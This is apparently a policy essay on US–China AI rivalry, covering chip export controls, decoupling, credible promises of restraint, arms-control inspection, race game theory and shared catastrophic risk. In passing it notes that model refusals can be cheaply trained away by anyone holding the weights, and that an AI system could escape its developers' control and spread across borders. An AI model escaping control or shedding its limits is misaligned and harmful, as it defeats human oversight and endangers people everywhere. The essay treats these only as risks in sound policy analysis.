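The United States and China have partly separated their AI industries. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the rules by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, then one of its best chips, if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reports that officials saw this as a compromise, because a total ban would have helped the Chinese company Huawei sell its own AI chips.

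By the end of May 2026, the US administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. It is unclear how many they bought, because the Chinese government was discouraging imports. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

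In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that this supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Data-centre owners abroad now need an American licence to lease large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. Owners who already have such customers must get a licence or drop them by February. The rule exempts some commercial uses, such as social media.

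China restricts exports too. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a government licence to export several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users. This gave the Chinese government a say over any sale of TikTok, the video app that President Trump was pressing its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell. In 2025 China also began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chipmaking machines and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply.

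People who favour separation can argue that two countries with fewer dealings have fewer occasions to quarrel. Chapman and Roeder made a similar argument about new states after civil wars. If China made enough good chips at home, it would not have to fear an American embargo and would have one less reason to want Taiwan's factories.

Britain and Germany were important customers of each other when they went to war in 1914, which counts against the opposing argument that trade restrains governments because a war would end it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. If they expect to lose it, they may prefer to fight while they are still strong. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off sales in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps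 and colleagues, also cites Japan as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

A shortage of AI chips is less urgent than a shortage of oil, because it slows down laboratories, while an oil shortage can ground an air force. China is also replacing the American supplies it has lost. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei expects to have its next AI chip ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, although several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months. If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time is while the American and Chinese industries are separating, before China can replace those supplies.

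Separation also makes it harder for each country to see what the other is doing. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner knows roughly how much computing power it uses, and American officials can ask the owner. Those officials can learn much less about a company that trains its models on Huawei chips in China. In Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes, this lack of information can lead a government to attack on suspicion.

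Separation also does not remove the shift in power that might cause a war. An American superintelligence would threaten China just as much if the two countries shared no suppliers. Partition has a mixed record of keeping the peace even where an army must cross the new border to attack.

### Promises by the leader

The leading country could instead promise not to use its advantage to destroy its rivals' independence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They call this abuse "trampling", which they define as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but a rival that feared it might still attack.

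Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that penalties restraining the United States today may do little to deter it once it is far stronger. For example, a sum that seems enormous now might seem trivial after an AI-driven boom. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more aggressive when domination is within reach.

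Governments usually make promises credible through costly signals, which are actions a government would be unwilling to take if it planned to break its word. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, a cost paid only if the government breaks its word | Public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Domination may be worth more than a good reputation |
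| Sunk cost, paid immediately | Research on making AI systems obey limits | The money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word |
| Instalment cost, paid over time | Continuing to fund that research | The same as for a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost, recovered by keeping the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth too little, or the government may seize them back |

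Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100. If it would lose 60 by breaking a public promise, it would still gain 40 overall, so it would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to restrain it. Giving up 60 in advance would not restrain it, because dominating its rival would still leave it 100 better off. It would also gladly give up the 60 to avoid an attack by its rival, since an attack would take away its chance to dominate.

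Patell and Guest consider reducible costs one of the more promising kinds of signal. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest admit that this arrangement is far outside normal policy.

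A stronger kind of promise, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to trample its rivals. It might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to do so, or that refuse to help even when the government orders them to. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that produces them. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without these limits. Even a system that kept to its limits could invent something for civilian use that the military later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without them.

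Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence, which Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in the 1980s. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that shuts down over a rival's territory only has to track its own location, so this limit would be easier to agree on and harder to cheat.

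These findings are discouraging if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But Patell and Guest find that restraint works better when rivals are uncertain, which they consider more realistic. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if the United States gained the advantage and abused it, and 30 in a preventive war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of losing 100 is above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American promises must persuade it that the chance of abuse is below 30 per cent. But suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so. The chance of losing 100 is then 42 per cent even if the United States is sure to abuse its advantage, and American promises need only persuade the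 rival that the chance of abuse is below about 71 per cent.

Modest measures might be enough to reassure such a rival. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, which would make restraint depend less on one person's intentions. Promises don't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. But some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead the rival to think the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

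Uncertainty would also shrink as AI improved. In the example, a breakthrough that convinced the rival the advantage was real and close would bring back the 30 per cent limit, and measures that had been sufficient would suddenly fail. The United States would have to put stronger guarantees in place before a breakthrough, when there would be little political pressure to do so.

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy depends much less on trust. Frelinger and Mueller propose resilience and defence instead of trying to win the race or slow it. They based their plan partly on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

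If the leader's advantage in AI isn't decisive, a rival can ride it out and has little need for the leader's promises of restraint. If the advantage is decisive, no amount of preparation will protect the rival, and it can rely only on those promises. Since nobody knows whether the advantage will be decisive, a government might reasonably pursue both preparation and promises. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects with a large programme of resilience at home. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to work. His proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country ever faces sudden defeat.

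### What inspectors would see

Shared control requires each party to have some way to check that the others are keeping to the rules. An arms race is puzzling for the same reason as a war, since both sides could agree on the likely result and save the expense. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that agreements are rare because inspectors who can detect cheating can also discover military secrets, so states refuse to let them in. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could address this fear by admitting inspectors.

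An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If they do reveal other secrets, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both sides.

A simplified version of the model shows why fast-moving technologies are hard to control. Suppose that a state loses benefits worth 20 if its cheating is discovered, that a secret weapon would gain it 60, and that each attempt to build one costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is worth 5 on average before any penalty, so the state will comply if discovery is at least 25 per cent likely. A finished weapon reveals the cheating anyway, so inspectors need to catch only about 17 per cent of unsuccessful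 attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, cheating is worth 17, and inspectors must catch about 79 per cent of unsuccessful attempts.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor without entering each other's territory. They accepted inspections for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after they came to believe that the risk to their other secrets was mild.

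These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure reflects the size of the countries involved and does not mean that fear of inspection caused 40 per cent of all arming. But the same obstacle appears in three very different periods, so it is probably not unique to one rivalry.

AI seems to be a hard case for arms control. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and software is all three. Vaynman and Volpe, who examine how dual-use technology affects arms control in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), place AI in a "dead zone" in their essay for Kreps and colleagues. In this zone, military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is found throughout the armed forces and the economy. An inspector who could tell what a data centre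 was doing might also learn a company's trade secrets and a military's weaknesses.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and would be separate from the wider economy, so inspectors could monitor it without seeing much else. That might be true of a secret government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It isn't true of current AI development, because companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres that serve their customers, and sell those models to banks and hospitals.

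Inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty by counting chips. In late November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power to use a tool that checks the identity and location of their chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). A chip's location reveals little about the work it does, so governments might accept such checks. But China would be unlikely to trust a tool run by an American company, and smugglers already move chips secretly. A limit on chips would also restrain AI less as developers learned to do more with each one.

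Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower agreement, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI systems to use distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety procedures so that outsiders could tell them from civilian ones. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. The agreement could make later arms control easier. But it wouldn't limit what a civilian system could do, so it would offer little protection if a commercial model became superintelligent.

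A single international laboratory would need fewer inspections because scientists from each member country would work inside it. But any of those scientists could take what they had learned and continue the work at home, so the members would still have to watch for secret projects.

### When holding back pays

Even perfect inspection helps only if both countries would rather hold back than race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when they would. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either country races, both lose c, because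 an unsafe system could harm everyone.

Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is a country's average gain from racing against a cautious rival. If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, this gain is 12.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared danger costs 8 | Payoffs if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races | 74 for the racer, 50 for the other | 62 for the racer, 38 for the other |
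| Both race | 62 each | 50 each |

When the danger reduces payoffs by 8, each country does better by racing, so both end up with 62 instead of the 70 they would get if both were cautious. A promise to be cautious would fail because whoever broke it would get 74. When the danger reduces payoffs by 20, racing against a cautious country brings 62 rather than 70, so neither country has a reason to break the agreement. But a country that expects the other to race will race too, because it would get 50 by racing and 38 by being cautious. Katzke and Futerman think the race for superintelligence is like this second case, and that inspections could therefore prevent it by showing each country that the other was holding back.

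Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries invest over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Caution can then be the better choice even if the danger lowers a country's payoff by only 8, provided that caution brings more than racing in the rounds before AGI. That advantage per round must exceed 1 if the chance of AGI is 20 per cent a round, 4 if it is 50 per cent, and 16 if it is 80 per cent. An agreement that is easy to keep while AGI seems far away could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer.

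The model may make racing look better than it is by assuming that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If the loss from that danger rose from 20 to 35 when both countries raced, each would get 35 from joining the race and 38 from staying cautious, so caution would be the better choice even against a racer. The model's hopeful result also depends on both countries having the same beliefs about the danger. If only one thinks the danger is large, the other will keep racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

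### Sharing the wealth

Governments could also make racing less attractive by improving the outcome for whoever comes second. If B rose from 40 to 80 in the example, the gain from racing would fall from 12 to 4, and even a loss of 8 from the danger would make caution worthwhile.

Drexler has argued that advanced AI could create so much wealth that compromise would require little sacrifice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the transition to advanced AI, make the same case. Their argument depends on each additional dollar mattering less to someone already rich. Suppose that two countries each have wealth of 1, and that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If AI doubles their combined wealth, they can have 2 each or fight over 4, with the loser left at 1. A country that cares only about wealth would then fight if its chance of winning was above 50 per cent. If AI multiplies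 their wealth by 100, they can have 100 each or fight over 200. Because the second 100 would be worth much less to the country than the first, it should fight only if its chance of winning was above 87 per cent, even if the war destroyed nothing.

Tyssedal argues that technology can't end scarcity because status, security and power would stay scarce. Only one country can be the strongest, however rich the others become. A hundredfold increase in wealth doesn't make a country safer if its rival can afford a hundred times as many weapons. Those who want advanced AI for prosperity may therefore be easy to satisfy, but the governments most likely to go to war over it probably want security or power.

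The wealth would also arrive after the bargain, when a leader that had promised to share it would be strong enough to keep it all. Abundance therefore makes a deal more attractive but no more credible. A rival would be safer with a share it controlled from the start, such as its own data centres or a copy of the system, but the leader might refuse because such a share would also make the rival stronger. Mueller similarly thinks that rewards between rivals work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

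### Harms that cross any division

Separation offers no protection if one party's AI system endangers everyone. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a cautious country bears the full harm of its rival's recklessness. Ending all trade and contact with the rival would not reduce that harm. Someone could use an AI model built in one country to design a virus that spread to all the others, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control could spread beyond their country's borders.

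Separation could increase the danger by adding more projects to build advanced AI. If one project had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, five independent projects with the same risk would have about a 23 per cent chance of causing at least one. Competition might also lead each project to take more risks. But a single project would give whoever ran it enormous power, and nobody else would have a comparable system to check it. People who think catastrophe is unlikely may reasonably fear that concentration of power more.

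Katzke and Futerman point out that losing control would threaten the country that built the system as well as its rivals. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, provided they believe the danger is real. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) adds a moral reason. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they also have a duty not to cause grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that they should rule out strategies that risk irreversible catastrophe before pursuing the national interest. This rule gives no guidance on dealing with a rival that rejects it.

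Countries have sometimes agreed to stop a harm that crossed borders. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes, and a country that kept using the old chemicals gained no military advantage. A government asked to give up superintelligence might have no substitute, and might expect to gain a great deal by being the only one to refuse.

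An agreement between the United States and China could start with dangers that both already fear. Mazarr suggests the risk that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. Such an agreement would have to cover every country able to build a dangerous system, and the number of those countries would grow as the technology became cheaper. If one of them refused to join, the others would have to persuade it, accept the danger or use force.
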